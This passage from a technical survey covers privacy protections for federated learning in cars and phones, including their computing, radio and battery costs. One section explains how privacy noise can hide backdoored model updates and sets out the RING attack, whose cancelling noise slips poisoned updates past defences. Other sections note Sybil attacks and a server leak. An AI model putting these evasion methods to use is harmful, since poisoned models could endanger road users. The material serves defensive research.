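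Gül and colleagues don't report what share of the parameters the selective method encrypted. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.45, but clipping limits the length of the whole gradient to 1.2, so without noise no parameter could reach the threshold. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.45, which would push about a third of the parameters over the threshold. But the node multiplies the gradient by the learning rate before making the comparison, and learning rates are usually far below 1. If the researchers applied the formula as published, the node may have encrypted almost nothing.

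Selective encryption took 16 seconds longer than full encryption. Gül and colleagues attribute the extra time to choosing parameters and splitting the update into two parts. The packing may also contribute. Each node chooses different parameters, and the server can add encrypted lists only if their positions match, so the formula replaces omitted parameters with zeros. The encrypted list is therefore as long as it is with full encryption.

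The formal privacy guarantee is so weak that it rules out practically nothing. Gül and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 4 for a single round, but it adds up to about 49 over 120 rounds. Since $e^{48.94}$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$, an observation could be up to that many times more likely if a particular image was in the training data than if it wasn't. The noise may still hinder known reconstruction attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points.

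Adding noise was by far the slowest protection because the node must compute and clip a separate gradient for each training example or small group of examples, instead of one for the whole batch. All six nodes ran on one computer, so the ratios may be quite different on a car's processor, and the times don't include radio transmission.

### Noise as cover for a backdoor

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which noise made backdoors less effective, and examines whether the same noise also makes poisoned updates harder to detect.

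In one test, 30 nodes per round trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Malicious nodes added a white square to half of their images and relabelled those images. With two malicious nodes and no other defence, the backdoor worked 89 percent of the time if the malicious nodes skipped the privacy noise and 41 percent if they added it like the other nodes. With six malicious nodes, the noise lowered the success rate only from almost 100 percent to 97 percent.

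The next table adds defences that inspect updates, again with six malicious nodes. All figures are percentages, and an attack success rate of about 10 percent means the backdoor failed.

| Defence | Success if attackers skip the noise | Malicious updates accepted | Success if attackers add noise | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 10.7 | 4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| FLAME | 11.4 | 2 | 69.3 | 37 |
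| FLShield | 91.9 | 45 | 82.2 | 37 |
| MESAS | 99.8 | 89 | 79.6 | 88 |
| Multi-Krum | 100.0 | 98 | 77.5 | 36 |
| FreqFed | 100.0 | 98 | 12.1 | 7 |

Noise hid the attackers' poisoned updates very well from DeepSight and to some extent from FLAME. But FreqFed worked only when the attackers added noise, and Multi-Krum also worked better when they did. Whether noise hides poisoning therefore depends on what the defence compares.

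Multi-Krum fails because it selects the updates closest to their neighbours, which favours attackers who break the privacy protocol by adding no noise. If the noise in one update adds 1 to its squared distance from any other update, and there are no other differences, then the squared distance is 2 between two noisy honest updates, 1 between a noisy and a noise-free update, and 0 between two noise-free updates. With 30 nodes and six attackers, Multi-Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 22 nearest neighbours. An attacker without noise scores 17, while an honest node scores 38.

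Li and colleagues then designed an attack, called RING, that adds noise to each poisoned update but cancels it in the sum. Each malicious node draws random noise $z_j$, and the group subtracts its average:

$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k .$$

Suppose four malicious nodes draw 5, −3, 2 and −8 as noise for one parameter. They subtract the average, −1, from each value and add the results, 6, −2, 3 and −7, to their updates. Each update looks noisy, but the four added values sum to zero, so the noise doesn't weaken the backdoor in the global model. Secure aggregation uses the same kind of cancellation to protect honest nodes.

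RING doesn't disguise poisoned updates perfectly. Two attackers would add exactly opposite noise, which a defence could notice. With four attackers, each one's noise has three quarters of the normal variance. If a defence removes some of the attackers, the noise from the rest no longer cancels completely, although the remaining error is still smaller than with ordinary noise. RING also can't hide a large difference between poisoned and honest updates when that difference comes from the training data itself.

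Across four image and text datasets and six defences, the RING attack succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. Li and colleagues found that possible countermeasures all reduced accuracy or privacy. They used an $\varepsilon$ of 5 for digits and 20 for colour photographs; more noise would have hidden RING better but also damaged the model. The attackers need at least two nodes in the same round, which one car could achieve with a Sybil attack, by posing as several nodes.

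### Robust rules on encrypted updates

The server could also apply a robust rule to updates while they remain encrypted. Federated averaging needs only additions, but medians, trimmed means and Krum have to compare values. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing encrypted values takes a lot of computation. An ordinary program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs. If a program working on encrypted data did that, its running time would reveal something about the numbers, so it has to process every digit. Comparing every pair among ten cars takes 45 comparisons per parameter, or about 100 million for the whole driver-monitoring model.

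Designers therefore change the aggregation rule or the trust assumptions. *Lancelot* (2024) runs Krum-type rules on encrypted updates, but instead of taking the median of each parameter, it selects the whole update of one node based on its distance from the others. Lesaignoux and colleagues let the aggregator read every update, and outsiders can use cryptographic proofs to check that it excluded outliers and averaged the rest correctly. This protects against an aggregator that falsifies the result, but not against one that tries to learn private information from the updates.

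Other schemes divide the work between two servers and assume that the servers don't share the data they receive. In ShieldFL (2022), one server adds a random mask to the encrypted updates. The other helps decrypt the masked values and measures how similar each update is to a reference, such as the previous round's average. The similarity calculation is correct only if the update and the reference have the same mask, and Wu and colleagues showed that sharing a mask undermines the privacy protection.

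Suppose one parameter has a gradient of −0.35 in a car's update and 0.1 in the previous average. With a mask of 7, the second server receives 6.65 and 7.1. It can subtract the second from the first to get −0.45 without knowing the mask. Every participant knows the previous average, so the server needs only one compromised participant to recover the car's value of −0.35. Wu and colleagues cite similar leaks in two other schemes, PEFL and LSFL.

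Their fix multiplies the encrypted update by the encrypted reference first, then masks only the result, using fresh noise each time. The second server never receives a masked gradient, and the servers need two exchanges instead of four. The scheme still needs a trusted centre to hand out keys, and a malicious server could falsify the calculation, although it couldn't read the updates.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses two or more servers and can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Each node multiplies its encrypted update by a secret number $r$, the same for all nodes. The servers subtract the encrypted updates from one another and jointly decrypt the differences. Multiplying everything by $r$ doesn't change the order of the values or which updates are closest together, so the servers can sort using the decrypted differences. In tests with up to 40 percent malicious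 nodes, accuracy fell only slightly from about 90 percent.

The table shows the overhead for each of 50 nodes under a simpler rule that only limits the size of each parameter. Prio and ELSA are older systems that also use several servers.

| System | 100,000 parameters | 500,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | 14.3 s, 59 MB | 63.6 s, 262 MB |
| ELSA | 4.6 s, 52 MB | 17.5 s, 258 MB |
| PRoVeFL, two servers | 0.18 s, 10 MB | 0.73 s, 20 MB |

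The savings are large, but Kasyap and colleagues measured the times on a machine with 112 logical processors. Their traffic figures for larger models equal 20 to 40 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a car would send 45 to 90 megabytes for one update of the driver-monitoring model, compared with 9 megabytes without privacy protection.

The servers also send each other a lot of data. For a model with 100,000 parameters, Krum needed 0.11 gigabytes for ten nodes and 13 gigabytes for a hundred, while FLTrust needed 0.03 and 0.26 gigabytes. Roadside units and data centres with wired connections could probably handle this much data for ten cars.

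The shared number $r$ looks like a weak point. Suppose a curious server also controls two nodes, which send biases of −1 and −3. The server sees their difference, 2, multiplied by $r$, so a result of 14 means that $r$ is 7. It can then divide every other decrypted difference by 7 and work out each honest car's bias from the biases it already knows. Kasyap and colleagues prove that updates stay private as long as one server is honest, but the trimmed mean reveals these differences to the servers by design. Before relying on the scheme, an operator should check whether the proof covers a server that works with participants.

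### Proving that a hidden update is small

A node can also prove that its update is within a limit without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, which fixes the values but keeps them secret. Then it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed values are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. The server rejects any update without a valid proof.

An attacker can't skip this, which fixes the main weakness of clipping on the node. With a limit of 1 on changes to the bias, one attacker among ten cars can lower the average by only 0.1 per round. But if it does this in every round and the honest cars' updates don't offset it, the detector misses the person behind the van after six rounds.

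Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, combine such proofs with secure aggregation on a single server. They measured the cost to an ordinary node on one thread of an Apple M4, a recent laptop processor:

| Parameters, approximately | Computing time | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 s | 166 KB |
| 16,000 | 15 s | 660 KB |

Based on the same measurements, the message classifier would take about 7.6 seconds and 400 kilobytes, which is about 14 times its unprotected size. The driver-monitoring model is far larger than any model tested. If time and data size keep growing in proportion to model size, one update would take about 34 minutes and 70 megabytes.

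Earlier systems have other drawbacks. In EIFFeL, each node's work grows with the square of the number of nodes. RoFL and one version of ACORN must abandon the round when they detect cheating, so a single attacker can keep training from finishing. Another version of ACORN removes the cheater but needs 9 to 13 exchanges between the server and the nodes. Armadillo needs three, and ordinary nodes take part only in the first, so a car could leave after sending its update. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, an Armadillo round took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for messages.

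However, Armadillo depends on a committee of other nodes to help decrypt the sum. The tests used a committee of 512, which a roadside unit with ten cars in range could not assemble, but a city-wide server could recruit parked cars or charging phones.

Limits on update size mainly stop attackers who scale up their updates. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped scaled-up backdoors, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks get past such limits. A limit at that level would also force one in ten honest nodes to shrink its update, and a car that drives mostly at night could often be one of them.

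Nodes could in principle prove more than size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that a node carried out a training step correctly, but adds that practical systems favour proving simpler statements to keep the node's work manageable. Even a proof of correct training wouldn't stop label flipping, because a car could relabel its pedestrians as empty road and then carry out every training step correctly.

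## What protection costs a vehicle and a pedestrian's phone

Encryption, masks and noise need much less computing than zero-knowledge proofs, but they also use other resources. A node needs processor time and memory to prepare an update and radio time to send it, and a phone also uses battery charge and mobile data. The resource that runs out first determines whether the node can use the protection.

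Few researchers have measured the overhead of protection in a moving car. The closest evidence comes from phones, embedded chips, and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson boards.

### Encrypting on small processors

Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, ran an encrypted round on a Raspberry Pi 4 with a 1.5 GHz processor. Their protocol combines multi-key CKKS with pairwise masks, so the server can decrypt only the sum and each node sends one message per round. With 50 nodes and 8,192 values per update, each node took 0.43 seconds to create its keys, encrypt its update and add its masks, and sent a 787-kilobyte message. All the nodes and the server ran on the same Pi, so the times exclude network delays. The tested version also can't finish a round if a node drops out, which is a serious limitation for cars.

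*Zeppelin* (2026) compares encryption times on even smaller chips. The last two columns of the table below are estimates, calculated by multiplying each measured time by the number of ciphertexts a model fills.

| Processor | Measured | Message classifier (7,138 parameters) | Driver-monitoring model (2.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | 2,048 values in 737 ms | 2.9 s | 13 min |
| Cortex-A7, 494 MHz | 2,048 values in 77 ms | 0.3 s | 83 s |
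| Raspberry Pi 4, including keys and masks | 8,192 values in 432 ms | 0.4 s | 116 s |
| Cortex-M55, 800 MHz | 4,096 values in 8.8 ms | 0.02 s | 4.7 s |

The M4 and A7 ran CKKS. The M55 ran BFV, the scheme for whole numbers, and used instructions that process several numbers at once, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, good software clearly matters. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) reports 24 milliseconds per encryption on a fast Intel laptop processor at a similar security setting, nearly three times as long as on the M55.

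Whether encryption takes longer than training depends on the model. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), encryption and decryption took longer than training in five of nine settings, and training took longer mainly where the model was small. *FedBit* (2025) used a hardware accelerator to cut encryption's share of a round from 52 to 4.5 percent for a model that classifies small photographs.

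Memory is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Practical Encrypted Computing for IoT Clients* (2021), a 528 MHz embedded board ran out of memory at the largest encryption setting, but that setting uses polynomials four times as long as those usually chosen for averaging updates. In driver-monitoring tests by Gül and colleagues, peak memory rose from 0.66 gigabytes with plain averaging to 1.9 gigabytes with full encryption. A Jetson Orin Nano has 8 gigabytes, but they leave measurements on automotive hardware to future work.

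### Masks and noise

Masking takes little computation. For the driver-monitoring model, a node that shares masks with nine others must generate about 80 megabytes of random numbers, which should take a phone around a second. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) measured a different scheme, based on secret sharing. Excluding preparation that the nodes can do beforehand, its calculations during a round took less than 0.3 seconds on one processor core for a model with 454,922 parameters. The time grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 2.2 million parameters would take about 1.5 seconds.

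The time that adding noise takes depends on what the noise protects. Clipping a finished update and adding noise to it takes very little time and hides the node's contribution as a whole. Gül and colleagues found in their tests that protecting each training example separately made training 23 times slower.

That factor may be due more to the software than to the method. Gül and colleagues used TensorFlow Privacy, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that the overhead in TensorFlow Privacy has historically been much larger than in its own, newer library. On a desktop graphics card, the paper reports, the newer library slowed convolutional networks by a little over a factor of two, while Opacus, another popular library, exceeded a factor of ten in some cases. Even within one study, *PrivacyBench* (2026), federated training with differential privacy took between 0.9 and 24 times as long as the baseline,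 depending on the model and the data.

None of these three studies used an embedded board, but *DART* (2025) reports measurements from one, a Jetson Orin Nano. Training an 11-million-parameter image model on a batch of 64 small images took 0.39 seconds and 1.43 joules. At that rate, 100 batches would take an estimated 39 seconds without protection, 78 seconds if protecting each example doubles the work, and 15 minutes if it multiplies the work by 23. A car can do this work between roadside units, so even 15 minutes may be acceptable.

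### The link budget for a passing car

Sending the encrypted update is harder. An unencrypted update of the driver-monitoring model is 8.8 megabytes, while an encrypted one fills 538 ciphertexts of 4,096 values each.

The size of a ciphertext follows from the settings that Gül and colleagues chose. It consists of two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients each. The software stores every coefficient as three 8-byte words, so a ciphertext takes up

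$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times 3 \times 8 = 393{,}216 \text{ bytes}.$$

Emmaka and Tran's measurement agrees, since 787 kilobytes for 8,192 values is equivalent to 393 kilobytes for 4,096. They call this a twelvefold expansion because they count each original number as eight bytes, but most models use four-byte numbers, which makes the expansion 24-fold. The whole update grows to about 212 megabytes.

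Suppose the car sends it at 6 megabits per second, a common rate for Wi-Fi-based V2X radio. The next table adds two vehicle models, with sizes from *Vehicular Federated Learning for Pedestrian Detection under Adverse Image Conditions* by Fittipaldi, Avena and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Plain update | Time | Encrypted update | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | 7,138 | 29 KB | 0.04 s | 0.8 MB | 1 s |
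| Traffic-sign classifier | 275,000 | 1.1 MB | 1.5 s | 27 MB | 36 s |
| Driver monitoring | 2.2 million | 8.8 MB | 12 s | 212 MB | 282 s |
| YOLOv3 object detector | 65 million | 260 MB | 347 s | 6.2 GB | 2.3 hours |

At 80 km/h, a car crosses 450 metres of coverage in 20 seconds. In the downtown traffic that Al Mallah and colleagues simulated, it takes about 48 seconds. The unencrypted driver-monitoring update can finish within 20 seconds, but the encrypted one needs more than 48. The large object detector's update also takes too long in both cases, even without protection.

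Different encryption settings help, but not enough. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* lists a smaller secure setting with ciphertexts of about 112 kilobytes. If each one holds 2,048 values, the driver-monitoring update shrinks to 120 megabytes and takes 160 seconds. BFV fits 4,096 whole numbers into a ciphertext of that size, which would halve the time to 80 seconds but require rounding the weights.

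Masks suit a car much better because a masked number is only slightly longer than the original. The sum of ten numbers needs at most four extra bits, so a 32-bit value grows to 36 bits. The update is then 9.9 megabytes and takes about 13 seconds to send. The car still has to stay reachable for the protocol's other messages, but these are short.

These times assume that one car has the channel to itself. *FedPGT* (2026) models a system in which the roadside unit divides its radio capacity into blocks and can give each block to only one vehicle at a time. At 6 megabits per second, ten unprotected driver-monitoring updates would take about 117 seconds in total, so the channel could carry only four during a 48-second crossing. Contact time therefore limits the size of the model even without protection.

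A mobile network removes the 450-metre limit. *DisAgg* (2026) assumes 2 megabytes per second for uploads and 20 for downloads as typical of 5G. At those speeds, the plain update takes 4.4 seconds and the encrypted one takes 106. In 106 seconds, a car at 80 km/h travels 2.4 kilometres, and the network has to pass it from one base station to the next. Real uploads may be slower. On the test network in *FedJam* (2025), 5G had much longer upload delays than Wi-Fi, mainly because it reserved few time slots for uploads. Hayek, Kettimuthu and Chung (2025), in *Beyond Assumptions*, trained models on Raspberry Pis over real 5G, Wi-Fi and Ethernet links, and warn that common assumptions about communication time can mislead.

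### Battery and data on a walker's phone

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 320 seconds to cover the same 450 metres, so a 282-second upload would just fit. But in the design by Gül and colleagues, the server sends the new model back in encrypted form, which takes another 282 seconds at the same rate. The full exchange would take 564 seconds, which is too long even if no other device is using the channel. Over 5G, it would take about two minutes.

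Training a small model uses little charge. *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) measured one round of local training on three Google Pixel phones. Each phone trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, making five passes over 500 small colour photographs.

| Phone | Charge used | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 5 | 1.68 mAh | 23 J |
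| Pixel 7a | 3.76 mAh | 52 J |
| Pixel 8a | 5.04 mAh | 70 J |

The newest phone used the most energy, 5 mAh, which is only 0.1 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery. The driver-monitoring model works on images with 49 times as many pixels, so it would probably use considerably more energy.

To estimate the cost of protection, suppose a phone draws 3 watts while it encrypts or transfers data. This is an assumption, but small boards draw similar amounts during training. *EFFEKT* (2026) reports averages of 2.1 and 3.6 watts for Raspberry Pis, and the figures from *DART* work out at 3.7 watts for the Jetson. Suppose also that the phone encrypts as fast as the Raspberry Pi, and that a full battery holds 66.6 kilojoules, the figure that *Moss* (2025) gives for a Huawei phone. One round of the driver-monitoring model then costs the following, excluding training:

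| | Time | Energy | Share of battery | Data sent and received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 5G | 5 s | 15 J | 0.02% | 18 MB |
| Encrypted, 5G | 233 s | 700 J | 1.0% | 423 MB |
| Plain, roadside unit | 23 s | 70 J | 0.1% | 18 MB |
| Encrypted, roadside unit | 680 s | 2,040 J | 3.1% | 423 MB |

An owner might accept one such round, but Gül and colleagues trained for 120 rounds. If a phone took part in all of them over 5G, encryption and transfers would use about one and a quarter full charges and 51 gigabytes of data. Without encryption, the transfers would use about 3 percent of a charge and 2 gigabytes. Owners can recharge the battery every night, but many would use up their monthly data allowance well before the 120 rounds were over.

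The energy figures are rough. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) compared two formulas for estimating processor power on Android phones. The simple one, which many energy-aware systems use, was off by up to 959 percent, while the one that includes the processor's voltage was off by no more than 10 percent. But direct measurements of unencrypted training suggest the same order of magnitude. In *Moss*, a whole federated training run used 7.2 kilojoules on average, or 11 percent of a charge. Some competing methods used up to 79.6 kilojoules, more than a full battery.

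### When phones are allowed to train

Large phone deployments avoid both burdens by restricting when phones train. The protocol that Al Mallah and colleagues adapted for cars accepted phones only if they were idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of restriction as normal for large systems such as those at Google, Apple and Meta. They report that these systems reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that the phones' computing power and memory have become the main bottleneck for larger models. This bottleneck differs from the one in the link budget above, but these phones are on Wi-Fi.

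The rule still applies in 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, count a phone as available for training Google's keyboard only when it is plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged. They followed 35.5 million such phones for 38 days while Google's older system trained a Japanese language model:

| What happened | Phones |
|---|---|
| Contributed to the model | 8.5 million |
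| Never received a task from the server | 20.5 million |
| Received at least one task but never finished one | 6.5 million |

The phones in the last row failed because they were interrupted, for example when they stopped meeting the conditions. A phone in a pedestrian's pocket would not meet those conditions to begin with.

Google's newer system moves the training off the phone. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them to servers, which train the model inside secure hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading the data. The phone releases its examples only for programs listed in a public log. In about six days, the system collected 17.8 million uploads and used them all. Interruptions became rare because each phone had little to do.

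If the server computes the updates, a poisoner can no longer send a bias of −11. They can only upload false examples, which have a much weaker effect, as the label-flipping calculations showed. But the owner's data leaves the phone, and its privacy depends on secure hardware whose protection has known limitations, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. The method also suits typed text better than camera images, because a thousand uncompressed images at the size used for driver monitoring take up 150 megabytes, far more than a plain model update.

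An operator could try to relax the Wi-Fi rule, but using hundreds of megabytes of mobile data per training round would need the phone owner's clear consent. Background use of mobile data is a sensitive subject. Under Google's updated Play terms, in force since 29 July 2026, Android system services may use mobile data while the owner isn't using the phone. According to Digital Trends' *Android's background data habit is now written into Google Play's fine print*, the change followed a $135 million settlement over allegations that idle phones sent mobile data without their owners' knowledge.

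### How constrained vehicles are

Talpur and Gurusamy wrote in 2021 that authentication methods, including key-based ones, are hard to implement in "low-powered vehicle security systems". This was already doubtful for signatures, since the chip described earlier, which checks them quickly, dates from 2014. Fittipaldi and colleagues say more cautiously that devices in vehicles may have limited processing power and memory.

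Both claims fit the on-board unit, which needs only enough computing power to run a radio and handle short messages, but they fit the computers that run automated driving much less well. *DART* gives the Jetson Orin Nano's capacity as up to 67 trillion operations a second, and Nvidia rates its Drive Orin computer for cars at 254 trillion. These ratings are for the low-precision arithmetic used to run a finished model, so they overstate how fast the computers can train one. Even so, these computers are so much more powerful than an on-board unit that "a vehicle" is too broad a category to be much use when choosing a protection.

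Energy is a minor concern in either case. At the Jetson's rate, a thousand training batches use 1.4 kilojoules, or about 0.4 watt-hours, which is as much as an electric car uses to drive two or three metres.

The driving computer may have little spare capacity for training, because it has to detect pedestrians and vehicles, predict their paths and plan the car's own path, all within fixed deadlines. Other programs monitor the driver, check incoming safety messages and look for intrusions. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) notes that training strains memory and storage as well as the processors, so training could delay these tasks even when some processor cores are free. The carmaker may also cap the computer's power to limit heat. In the *FedJam* tests with four nodes, training took 575 minutes at 15 watts and 451 minutes at the highest power setting.

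*A Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Federated AI Framework for Smart Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Din and Ali, 2026) provides some evidence that a modest computer can handle both kinds of work. Din and Ali used Jetson Nano boards, an older and much weaker model than the Orin, to detect intrusions in a simulated vehicle network. Their design, which includes secure aggregation and noise, added about 14 percent to the processor load, and each detection took less than 50 milliseconds. But the boards weren't also driving a car, and the 14 percent figure doesn't separate the load added by protection from the load added by training.

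Unlike braking, however, training can usually wait, so a car could run the protected training at low priority or after it has parked. For a well-equipped car, the remaining constraint is the time it has to send the result.

### Ways to fit the budget

The simplest way to save time is to train a smaller model. Encrypting the message classifier takes well under a second on most of the chips above, and sending it takes about one second. Small classifiers of numerical data also need this protection more than most models, because their updates reveal more. But a small model can do less. Fittipaldi and colleagues point out that the traffic-sign model with 275,000 parameters only classifies signs, whereas a car first has to find them in the scene.

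For a large model, nodes can train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the rest unchanged. In *Federated Learning for LLMs over Mobile Networks* (2026), adapter updates for a language model were about 6.3 megabytes, which would take 8.4 seconds to send at 6 megabits per second. Using an adapter reduces radio time much more than memory use, because the node still has to hold and run the whole model during training. It also limits how far the model can change.

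Compression works well with masks. If each car rounds its values to 8 bits, a masked sum of ten needs 12 bits per parameter. An update for the driver-monitoring model is then 3.3 megabytes, and ten cars can send theirs one after another in 44 seconds, just within the 48-second crossing. Rounding loses some detail from each update, and it doesn't shorten an ordinary CKKS ciphertext, whose length doesn't depend on the precision of its values. To save time with CKKS, the cars have to send fewer parameters. Sending 5 percent of them would take 27 ciphertexts and 14 seconds, but all the cars would have to choose the same ones, and the model would learn more slowly.

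In the most extreme compression, each device sends only the sign of each change, which tells the server whether a parameter should go up or down, and the server follows the majority. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* protects votes of this kind. Voting also weakens model replacement, since an attacker who wants to lower the bias by 10 gets the same single vote as a car that wants to lower it by 0.1. But the one car that drives at night is outvoted, as it was with the median.

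Nodes can also take part less often. Gül and colleagues' 120 rounds would take four months at one round per night, so this schedule suits driver monitoring better than traffic forecasts. *FedHENet* (2026) needs only one round. Encryption made its messages 2.25 times as long and took 0.84 seconds per node. However, a car that misses that round contributes nothing, and no later round can dilute a poisoned contribution.

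Taking part less often also helps privacy. In Google's newer keyboard system, each phone contributed to at most 3 of 5,000 rounds instead of 8, and its contributions were further apart. The system needed a little over half as much noise for the same level of privacy.

Uploading overnight relaxes nearly every limit. A parked car or a charging phone on home Wi-Fi can send 212 megabytes in under two minutes at 2 megabytes per second, without using mobile data. Its updates can go to a city-wide server, where thousands of nodes share the noise and a committee can help with decryption.

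The model will then be at least a day behind the traffic. The timing also affects which vehicles take part. Cars parked on the street may have neither Wi-Fi nor a charger. In Google's older keyboard system, the server was more likely to choose phones available at unpopular times. A city that copied this rule would receive updates more often from a taxi that works nights and charges at noon than from a commuter's car that charges at night along with everyone else's.
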